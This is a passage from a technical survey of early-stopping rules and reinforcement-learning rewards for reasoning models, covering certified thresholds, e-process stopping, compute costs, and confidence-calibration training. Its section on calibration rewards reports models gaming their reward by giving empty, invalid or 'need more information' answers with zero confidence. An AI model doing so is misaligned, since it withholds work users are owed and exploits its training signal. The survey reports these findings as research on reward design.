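If the model gives up at step 6 of 10 and would have been right only at step 10, the loss is 0.2. A 5% limit on the average loss could therefore let the rule abandon up to 25% of all questions, even though the model would have solved them by step 10. Lost-correct risk would count each of these questions as a full loss.

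Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME and chose thresholds on 50 labelled questions in each of 40 random splits. The risk on the remaining questions stayed below the target when they used the Hoeffding margin, but exceeded it in many splits when they didn't. They compared several signals and many thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, so their guarantee strictly applies only to a single combination of signal and threshold fixed in advance.

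The lower threshold was most useful on hard sets of questions. When at least half the questions were unsolvable, many traces ran to the token limit under the upper threshold alone, and adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. The lower threshold added little when solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones by three to one.

Giving up on some questions can still make the remaining answers less reliable. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If the lower threshold makes it give up on 40 of the questions it got right and 5 of those it got wrong, the error rate among the remaining answers rises from 20% to 27%. The number of wrong answers falls from 20 to 15, so a limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions still holds.

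*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* is about questions that are ambiguous or lack necessary information. Its two methods monitor the trace for phrases such as "cannot determine" and "missing information", and can end the reasoning and have the model ask for clarification. One method limits the probability of stopping too early on a well-posed question. The other models the gaps between such phrases as a renewal process, in which the gaps are independent draws from the same distribution, and applies a sequential test. The paper reports its largest gains in mathematics.

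The method can meet its limit on false alarms and still miss many ill-posed questions. A rule that never halts would also meet the limit, just as full reasoning has zero lost-correct risk. These guarantees limit the harm from stopping, but experiments have to show whether stopping is useful.

### Learned rules and static budgets

Dong and colleagues compare LearnStop, a learned stopping rule, with a static budget under the same 5% limit on lost-correct risk. LearnStop prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens. At each checkpoint, a logistic regression estimates the probability that stopping is safe. The regression uses eight features, which cover the number of tokens so far, the confidence of the provisional answer, its agreement with earlier ones, and the frequency of words such as "wait".

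The researchers label stopping as safe if the provisional answer is right or if full reasoning would also end in a wrong answer. The rule can therefore learn to stop on questions the model can't solve. The model still answers these questions, and the user can't tell these answers from the ones where it stopped because it was right.

The experiments covered 15 combinations of four open models and five benchmarks, with 50 random divisions of each benchmark into a tuning half and a test half. On average, LearnStop saved 22.7% of the tokens and the static budget saved 20.5%, but the results varied widely. The table also includes a policy that stops on a single signal, chosen from confidence, entropy, agreement between answers and sudden jumps in confidence:

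| Benchmark and model | Tokens saved, single signal | Static budget | LearnStop | Accuracy, full reasoning → LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% → 93.9% |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-7B | 3.1% | 16.5% | 8.2% | 83.0% → 80.0% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 13.7% | 25.2% | 92.2% → 89.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 25.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% → 79.6% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 6.1% | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% → 62.3% |

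The single-signal policy saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected, the threshold must be cautious to meet the 5% limit, so it rarely stops the model early. The four signals include those behind DEER and EAT, although the researchers did not reproduce those systems in full. A stopping rule compared only with full reasoning can therefore look more useful than it is, because a simple token limit might save as much.

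LearnStop did best on free-form mathematics with the two Qwen3 models, where it saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the static budget. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more on average for all four models. Much of its saving came from questions that full reasoning gets wrong (18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro), where it cuts off every long trace at no risk. The smaller MMLU-Pro differences are uncertain. With new traces from Qwen3-8B, the result ranged from 5.2 points in favor of the static budget to 3.4 points in favor of LearnStop.

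GPQA has many wrong answers too, but its token budget has to be large. For one in ten of the questions that full reasoning got right, the answer took at least 5,835 to 7,524 tokens to settle, depending on the model. A single limit has to be high enough for these questions, whereas LearnStop can stop sooner on the others.

The better choice also depends on the acceptable risk. As the risk limit rose from 5% to 20%, the leading method changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA, LearnStop was 14.6 points ahead at the 5% limit and 3.6 points behind at 20%.

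### The price of checking

The comparison so far counts only generated tokens, which is fair if the software can branch from its stored copy of the trace to get a provisional answer. Through an ordinary commercial interface, each check resends the prompt and the partial trace, and resuming the reasoning resends them again.

With a 1,060-token trace, as in the ages example, and a 100-token prompt, a rule that checks at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and stops at 768 generates about 270 fewer tokens than full reasoning. But it re-sends 4,428 tokens. If a re-sent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, the checks cost as much as 1,107 generated tokens, far more than the rule saves.

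Dong and colleagues found that, for Qwen3 on mathematics, checking at all 14 points stopped being worthwhile when a re-sent token cost more than 2.6% to 7.9% of the price of a generated one. A re-sent token costs about 2.5% of that price with a discounted cache and about 25% without one. At 25%, full reasoning with Qwen3-32B was cheaper than using LearnStop at any certified threshold on either GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. The static budget, which makes at most one early check, still saved 23.6% on GSM8K and 25.5% on MMLU-Pro. Checking at only two or four points makes LearnStop viable at higher prices but gives it fewer chances to stop.

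Developers can use the labelled questions to choose between the two kinds of rule. Dong and colleagues tested both kinds and used whichever passing rule saved the most. This saved 23.7% on average, more than always using either kind. It did worst for Qwen3-32B on GPQA, where the selected policies saved 7.6% on average, while LearnStop alone saved 19.2%. Only 99 questions were available for tuning in that case. Testing two kinds of rule means dividing the 5% between them, so $p$ must be at most 0.025. One mistake in 99 questions gives $p = 0.039$, which would pass if only one kind were tested but fails with two. Even without a mistake, certification with two kinds needs at least 72 questions.

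On the researchers' own hardware, response times fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop took 80% as long as full reasoning, and the static budget took 93%. Even with the cache off, LearnStop took only 4% longer per generated token than full reasoning, because models read text much faster than they write it. Re-reading the trace is therefore unlikely to explain all of the slowdown that Xiang and colleagues measured for DEER.

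### Moving to new questions

A certified threshold can fail badly on a different task. Dong and colleagues took rules certified on one benchmark to keep lost-correct risk within 5% and applied them unchanged to another. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 transfers, with risks as high as 50.8% and 45.0% respectively. Adapting to each question didn't make LearnStop any safer than the static budget.

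Most of the failures occurred when a rule tuned on short traces was applied to longer ones. In 22 such transfers, the static budget exceeded the limit 17 times and LearnStop 16 times. With Qwen3-8B, the rules tuned on GSM8K lost 22.6% and 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500. This may also be why LYNX, which tuned its threshold on MATH, did so poorly on AIME with QwQ-32B. In the opposite direction, the rules almost always stayed within the limit, but they were too cautious and saved less than they could have.

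Retuning the threshold on the new task brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 cases, but retuning requires enough labelled questions. With 50 or fewer, no early-stopping rule could pass, so the procedure fell back to full reasoning. With 200, the static budget saved 19.1% of the tokens on average, compared with 23.8% when half of the benchmark was available for tuning.

Wang and colleagues had better results with their upper threshold. When they moved it from short traces to long ones, or between AIME and GPQA, the risk mostly stayed within the target, except when the signal was the number of tokens. The lower threshold was less reliable on longer traces because its shape depends on their length. The wide Hoeffding margin may have absorbed part of the shift, since it leaves room for more mistakes than the developers expect.

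Developers can't detect such a failure from the answers their service returns, because they also need to know what full reasoning would have produced. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly running full reasoning on a labelled sample of incoming questions. Their tests switch between benchmarks, which is a larger change than most in everyday use, so a deployed rule may degrade more slowly.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

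Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, try to avoid labelled questions altogether. Their method, CES, accumulates evidence within each trace. Wald's test does this too, but it requires knowing how likely a check is to pass when the answer is right and when it is wrong. CES only tests whether a signal tends to move in a particular direction.

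An e-process measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the signal will move that way:

$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\phi_i)$$

The outcome $\phi_i$ of each bet lies between −1 and 1. The stake $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier outcomes. With a stake of 0.5, an outcome of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and an outcome of −0.4 multiplies it by 0.8. Thirteen outcomes of 0.4 in a row at that stake would raise the wealth from 1 to 10.7.

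If the signal has no tendency to move in that direction, then

$$\mathbb E[\phi_t\mid\text{past}]\le0$$

and the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever becomes large:

$$P\Bigl(\sup_t E_t\ge\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\le\alpha$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. This bound holds over the whole trace, so the software can check after every step. An ordinary 10% test repeated at every step would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

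CES runs two such processes on the same signal $s_t$. The commit stream bets that the signal will be above its slow-moving average $e_t$, and the abstain stream bets that it will fall:

$$e_t=0.05\,s_t+0.95\,e_{t-1},\qquad \phi_t^+=s_t-e_t,\qquad \phi_t^-=\operatorname{sign}(s_{t-1}-s_t)$$

The model returns its provisional answer if the commit stream reaches $1/\alpha$ first, and declines to answer if the abstain stream does. If neither stream reaches $1/\alpha$, the model finishes its reasoning. The two streams rarely trigger together because a rising signal moves the commit stream toward the threshold and the abstain stream away from it.

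The signal can be confidence, the entropy used in EAT, or stability. Stability is the number of latest provisional answers that match, up to eight, divided by eight. It worked best overall. Confidence and entropy tend to level off once the reasoning is on track, and a flat signal soon stops adding to the gambler's wealth.

### CES against Conformal Thinking

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 combinations of three models and four mathematics benchmarks. Full reasoning got 72.6% of the questions right on average. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached using no more than a given share of the tokens full reasoning used. It uses the best signal for Conformal Thinking and stability for CES. Declining to answer counts as wrong.

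| Tokens used, at most | Commit or decline: Conformal Thinking, CES | Commit only: Conformal Thinking, CES |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.8%, 51.7% | 48.5%, 49.1% |
| 60% | 44.5%, 61.6% | 61.4%, 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.2%, 67.7% | 68.3%, 69.0% |

CES was far ahead when the methods could decline to answer, but only 0.6 to 2.3 points ahead when they could only commit to an answer. Most of its advantage therefore comes from better decisions about when to give up.

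Conformal Thinking had only 50 labelled questions per split for tuning. At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding margin for 50 questions is 17 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a risk target below 17%, even if it makes no mistakes. The binomial test could certify a risk of 5.8% with the same questions. Comparing CES with the binomial test would show more clearly how much CES gains from its own design.

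CES doesn't need labelled questions to run, but the results in the table come from trying many values of $\alpha$ and reporting the best accuracy at each level of token use. A user who wants a particular accuracy would still need labelled questions to find the right $\alpha$.

### What Ville's inequality leaves out

The CES guarantee limits false alarms, which are commitments made when the signal has no upward tendency, whether or not the answer is right. If the signal tends to rise, the condition for Ville's inequality doesn't hold, so the guarantee places no limit on commitments, even if every answer is wrong.

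A stable wrong answer is enough to cause this. Suppose a model gives the same wrong provisional answer after every step. The stability signal rises from 1/8 to 1 as matching answers accumulate. With Lee and colleagues' smoothing and betting rules, and a moving average that starts at the signal's first value, the wealth passes 10 at step 15 and 100 at step 27, so CES would commit to the wrong answer at either $\alpha=0.1$ or $\alpha=0.01$. The wealth would be the same if the repeated answer were right.

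Confidence has a similar problem, because it tends to rise during reasoning even when it is perfectly calibrated.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often a commitment lost an answer that full reasoning would have got right:

| | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average, share of all questions | 26% | 13% |
| Range across the 12 combinations | 16% to 41% | 7% to 25% |

This quantity, the lost-correct risk for commitments, is several times higher than $\alpha$ in most combinations at $\alpha=0.1$ and in all of them at $\alpha=0.01$. The same $\alpha$ can be reused on a new task without tuning, but it produces very different error rates on different tasks.

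Lee and colleagues derive a weaker bound for signals that tend to rise. If the expected final wealth is at most $c$, the chance of a commitment is at most $\alpha c$. Their estimates of $c$ for the commit stream range from 158 to 1,118. At $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is therefore between 1.58 and 11.18, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The paper's guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers. Its limitations section states this correctly, but its conclusion describes the hypothesis under test as "stopping is unsafe". Lee and colleagues recommend adding a tuning step for users who need a limit on wrong answers. Learn-then-Test could provide one, with different values of $\alpha$ as the candidate thresholds, but CES would then need the labelled questions it was designed to avoid.

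## Training models to stop and to report confidence

The stopping rules in the previous sections monitor a model that is already trained. Developers can also train the model to stop sooner, or to state a confidence that matches its accuracy. Both kinds of training usually use reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to each question, scores them with a reward formula, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The two aims could conflict, because rewarding short responses may lead the model to skip checks that support its answer, while rewarding accurate confidence may lead it to write more.

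### Learning whether to think

The simplest decision to train is whether to reason at all. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two small models from the DeepSeek-R1 family to choose at the first token whether to write a reasoning trace or skip it. In a pilot study on MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well without a trace as with one on the three easiest of five difficulty levels.

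Each response earns

$$A=\delta\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{no trace}]+R-\bar R_{\text{ref}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average accuracy on the question, and $\delta$ is a bonus for skipping the trace, set to 0.05 in the main experiments. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time without a trace and 93% with one, skipping scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.93. If the figures are 50% and 80%, reasoning scores higher.

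The original model almost never skips its trace, so ordinary sampling would give it no examples of skipping to learn from. The researchers therefore began half of the training responses with the end-of-thinking marker. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after | Responses without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% → 91.0% | 682 → 309 | 99.6% |
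| MATH-500 | 90.2% → 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3% |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, shortened its responses by 53% on average and gained 2.4 points of accuracy. The bonus for skipping did not produce this gain, since the same training without the bonus ($\delta=0$) raised accuracy by 5.5 points and shortened responses by 33%. With $\delta=0.1$, responses were 64.5% shorter and accuracy fell by half a point. Some of the improvement may come from the 16,000-token limit, which probably cut off some of the smaller model's AIME responses before training, when they averaged 12,073 tokens.

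The model makes this choice before it has worked anything out, so it can only go by how hard the question looks. Once it starts a trace, the bonus doesn't reward it for stopping after 500 tokens instead of 5,000.

### Penalizing text after the first correct answer

Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, train the model to stop at the right point within a trace. They first fine-tune it on concise examples, either the shortest correct response out of eight or responses without the usual summary before the final answer. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

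$$R=R_C-\lambda\,\frac{L-L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

where $R_C$ rewards correctness and proper format, $L$ is the length of the response, and $L_{\text{first}}$ is its length up to the first correct answer. The penalty applies only if the final answer is correct, and $\lambda$ is 1. A correct response of 1,000 tokens that first reaches the answer at token 400 loses 0.6 points. A response that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it at the very end loses nothing.

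According to the abstract, this shortened responses by 28% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for Qwen3-32B, and lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.5 points. The drops in the results table are slightly different. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 68.7% for the 8B model and from 74.8% to 72.2% for the 32B model.

The researchers rank methods mainly by a score that combines accuracy and length, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from 71.6 to 76.6. The score is defined as accuracy averaged over a range of token limits, with no credit for responses over the limit. A score defined this way can never exceed ordinary accuracy, but both of these scores are higher than the model's ordinary accuracy. The published scores must come from a different calculation, so it is safer to compare methods on accuracy and length separately.

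### Idle repetition or useful checks

The reward can discourage even a perfect check. Suppose the model's first answer is right with probability $a$, and a check that takes up a share $s$ of the response would find and repair every mistake. Counting a correct answer as 1 point, the model earns $a$ on average without the check and

$$a(1-s)+(1-a)$$

with it. The check pays only if $a<1/(1+s)$. If it takes up half the response, a model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 without the check and 0.6 with it, even though the check would raise its accuracy to 100%.

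The trained models did not go this far, perhaps because the reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps. In one AIME problem about a lottery, the original Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer, 116, and then checked it seven times. One trained version made two or three checks and the other made none. The original model's sixth check used a different method, which makes it much better evidence than a repetition. Rakotonirina and colleagues observed that training also reduced checks that use a different method, and acknowledge that this may affect performance.

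Training also shortened wrong responses, although the penalty applied only to correct ones. This suggests that the model partly learned to be brief in general, rather than to recognize when its answer was right. Another weakness is that the software finds the first correct answer by matching text. If the right number appears as a guess or an intermediate result, the software counts the derivation that follows as surplus.

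The small loss of accuracy shows that most of the removed text made no difference to the final answer, as earlier studies would suggest, since they found that most checks only confirm an answer. Accuracy and length don't measure how often the remaining checks would catch a mistake. The model could also have lost more answers than the net drop of 1.2 points suggests, if the shorter reasoning got other questions right. Researchers could test whether training removed useful checks by planting errors in traces and counting how often the model notices them before and after training. The same questions apply to SAGE's training variant, which adds short traces found by a search.

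### Why rewarding correct answers leaves confidence untrained

Suppose a model's answer is correct with probability $q$, and the model also reports a confidence $c$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $q$ whatever the value of $c$. Reporting 100% confidence gets the same expected reward as reporting 60%, so this reward does not train the model to report its confidence accurately.

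The probability the model gives to its answer is different, because this reward pushes it toward 1. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, the expected reward is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option. If option A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a model that chooses A with probability $r$ earns

$$0.6r+0.4(1-r)=0.4+0.2r$$

The best choice is $r=1$. Both the answer probability and the agreement among samples then reach 100%, although the answer has only a 60% chance of being right.

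Concentrating probability in this way can also limit the gains from repeated sampling. Suppose a model gets each of two questions right in half of its samples. With eight samples, it has a 99.6% chance of getting a given question right at least once, which is useful if a program can check the answers. If training makes the model always right on one question and always wrong on the other, its average accuracy with a single sample is still 50%, but more samples no longer help.

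### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts the squared confidence error, as in the Brier score, from the reward for correctness. With $y=1$ for a correct answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one,

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

A correct answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one loses $c^2$. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is

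$$\mathbb E[R]=q-q(1-c)^2-(1-q)c^2=2qc-c^2=q^2-(c-q)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c=q$. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of success, which gives $q^2$. Because $q^2$ rises with $q$, the model still benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.20.

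Not every scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, the expected reward for accurate confidence is

$$q+q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

This is negative when $q$ is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would score higher on average by giving one than by attempting a question it has a 60% chance of getting right. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a guessing game, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On real questions, however, a model trained this way did not learn to do this.

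Removing the reward for correctness has the same effect. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found similar behavior when a model was trained first for correctness and then for confidence alone. The model began giving very short responses saying it needed more information, and it reported confidence near zero.

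Even the combined reward gives a weak incentive on hard questions, because $q^2$ is nearly flat close to zero. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward for correctness alone but only 0.0075 to RLCR's. Consistent with this, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model trained on correctness minus squared error left 11% of all questions and 22% of the hard ones unanswered. Overall, though, the model reached 66.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.070, compared with 43.9% and 0.457 for one trained on correctness alone. Such a large accuracy gap suggests that something else went wrong in the correctness-only training.

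### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The RLCR model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The results on HotpotQA were:

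| Training and response | Accuracy | ECE | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Correctness only, with an analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

The correctness-only model's ECE was exactly what it would have been if the model had always reported 100% confidence, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. RLCR raised AUROC to 0.69. Using the probability that the correctness-only model assigned to its answer as the confidence score gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36.

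The table also shows that most of the improvement in calibration remains without the analysis. The analysis comes after the answer, where Rakotonirina and colleagues penalize tokens, and it more than doubles the length of the response. Without it, the training lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.09 while adding only 21 tokens. The analysis lowered ECE by a further 0.06. These responses are very short, however, and the experiment doesn't show how the reward would affect traces of several thousand tokens.

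On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness, did equally well on ECE and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires running a second model. RLCR had less effect on Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

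Confidence trained in this way can also improve voting. Weighting votes by stated confidence beat a plain majority vote on average across seven datasets. But Althoubi tested models without this training and found no significant benefit from weighting votes by their confidence signals.

The derivation shows that the ideal response scores highest, but training may not find it. If a model solves a problem correctly and then states a confidence of 0.1, it earns only 0.19, so training barely reinforces the good solution. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the weight on the squared error traded accuracy against ECE, and called this way of combining the two aims brittle. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward but also has the model state its confidence in the reasoning process.

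### From mathematics to factual questions

Calibration learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on six datasets outside its training data, which was still much better than the correctness-only model's 0.46.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, found a more severe failure. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on factual questions, with thinking off. The last column of the table shows the ECE after their remedy, test-time calibration learning (TTCL):

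| Benchmark | Original model | RLCR on mathematics | RLCR, then TTCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.338 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.873 | 0.730 | 0.290 |
| SimpleQA | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.270 |
| TriviaQA | 0.735 | 0.599 | 0.426 |

After RLCR, the model got only 12.6% of NaturalQuestions right. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 86%.

The researchers' figures suggest that training on facts does transfer to mathematics, although they describe transfer in this direction as poor too. After RLCR training on facts, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.103 on AMC and 0.114 on MATH-500, compared with 0.131 and 0.158 after training on mathematics. One possible reason is that the model gets most factual questions wrong, so training on them teaches it to report low confidence, while training on mathematics gives it less practice at this.

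TTCL adapts the model to a new task without an answer key. It samples 32 responses to each question and gives a correctness reward of 1 to each response with the most common answer. Each response's confidence target is the share of samples that gave the same answer. If 20 responses answer A, 8 answer B and 4 answer C, the targets are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the confidence reward affects only the confidence rating, so a bad rating can't penalize good reasoning.

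This creates a risk of runaway agreement. If training makes the most common answer more common, its confidence target rises too, and this can repeat until the model gives the same answer every time with full confidence. TTCL therefore takes its targets from a slowly changing record of earlier samples. After each pass through the questions, the record keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the new samples. After ten passes, about 90% of the record's weight is still on the original model's answers.

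Using the share as the target matters greatly. Starting from the original Qwen3-8B, TTCL gave an ECE of 0.190 on NaturalQuestions, compared with 0.751 when the researchers treated the most common answer as correct and trained the model's confidence on that. The 0.190 is also better than the 0.290 in the table, so the earlier training on mathematics did not help here.

In effect, TTCL teaches a model to state in one response the confidence that would otherwise take 32 samples to measure. But that confidence is based on agreement, so if a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of samples, TTCL teaches it to be 90% confident in that answer. The researchers prove that TTCL's calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average difference between an answer's share of the samples and its actual chance of being right, but they don't bound $\epsilon$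 itself.

TTCL adapts to the same unlabelled questions it is then tested on, so the results don't show how well the new calibration would hold for later questions of the same kind.

### Training both together

A reward could combine the two aims by subtracting $k$ points per token from RLCR's reward:

$$R=y-(c-y)^2-kL$$

If the model's confidence is accurate, its expected reward is $q^2-kL$. Suppose a check changes the chance of being right from $q$ to $q'$, but the model will keep its answer either way. The expected value of $q'$ is still $q$, so the check is worth

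$$\mathbb E[(q')^2]-q^2=\mathrm{Var}(q')$$

before the length penalty. In the earlier example, an answer starts at 0.6 and moves to 0.77 if it passes a check or 0.2 if it fails. The check is worth 0.069 points even if the answer never changes, because the model can report a more informative confidence afterward. With a reward for correctness and brevity alone, the same check would be worth nothing, and any length penalty would discourage it.

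The combined reward also separates useful checks from repetition. Repeating an earlier check leaves $q$ unchanged, so it adds no expected reward and incurs the length penalty. The two aims therefore conflict much less than they appear to, provided the length penalty is small enough. This argument assumes that the model learns to update its confidence correctly, which the experiments on repeated text give reason to doubt.

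*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* estimates confidence at intermediate points in the reasoning and includes it in the reward along with the correctness of the final answer. Many stopping rules need better confidence estimates partway through a trace, although improving those estimates is not the same as training the model to stop.

*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a small model's confidence so that it can work with a larger one at lower cost. For each question, the confidence target is the share of the small model's sampled responses that are correct, so right and wrong responses to the same question have the same target. This is suitable for deciding which questions need the larger model, but it doesn't teach the small model to tell whether the answer it has just written needs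 another check.
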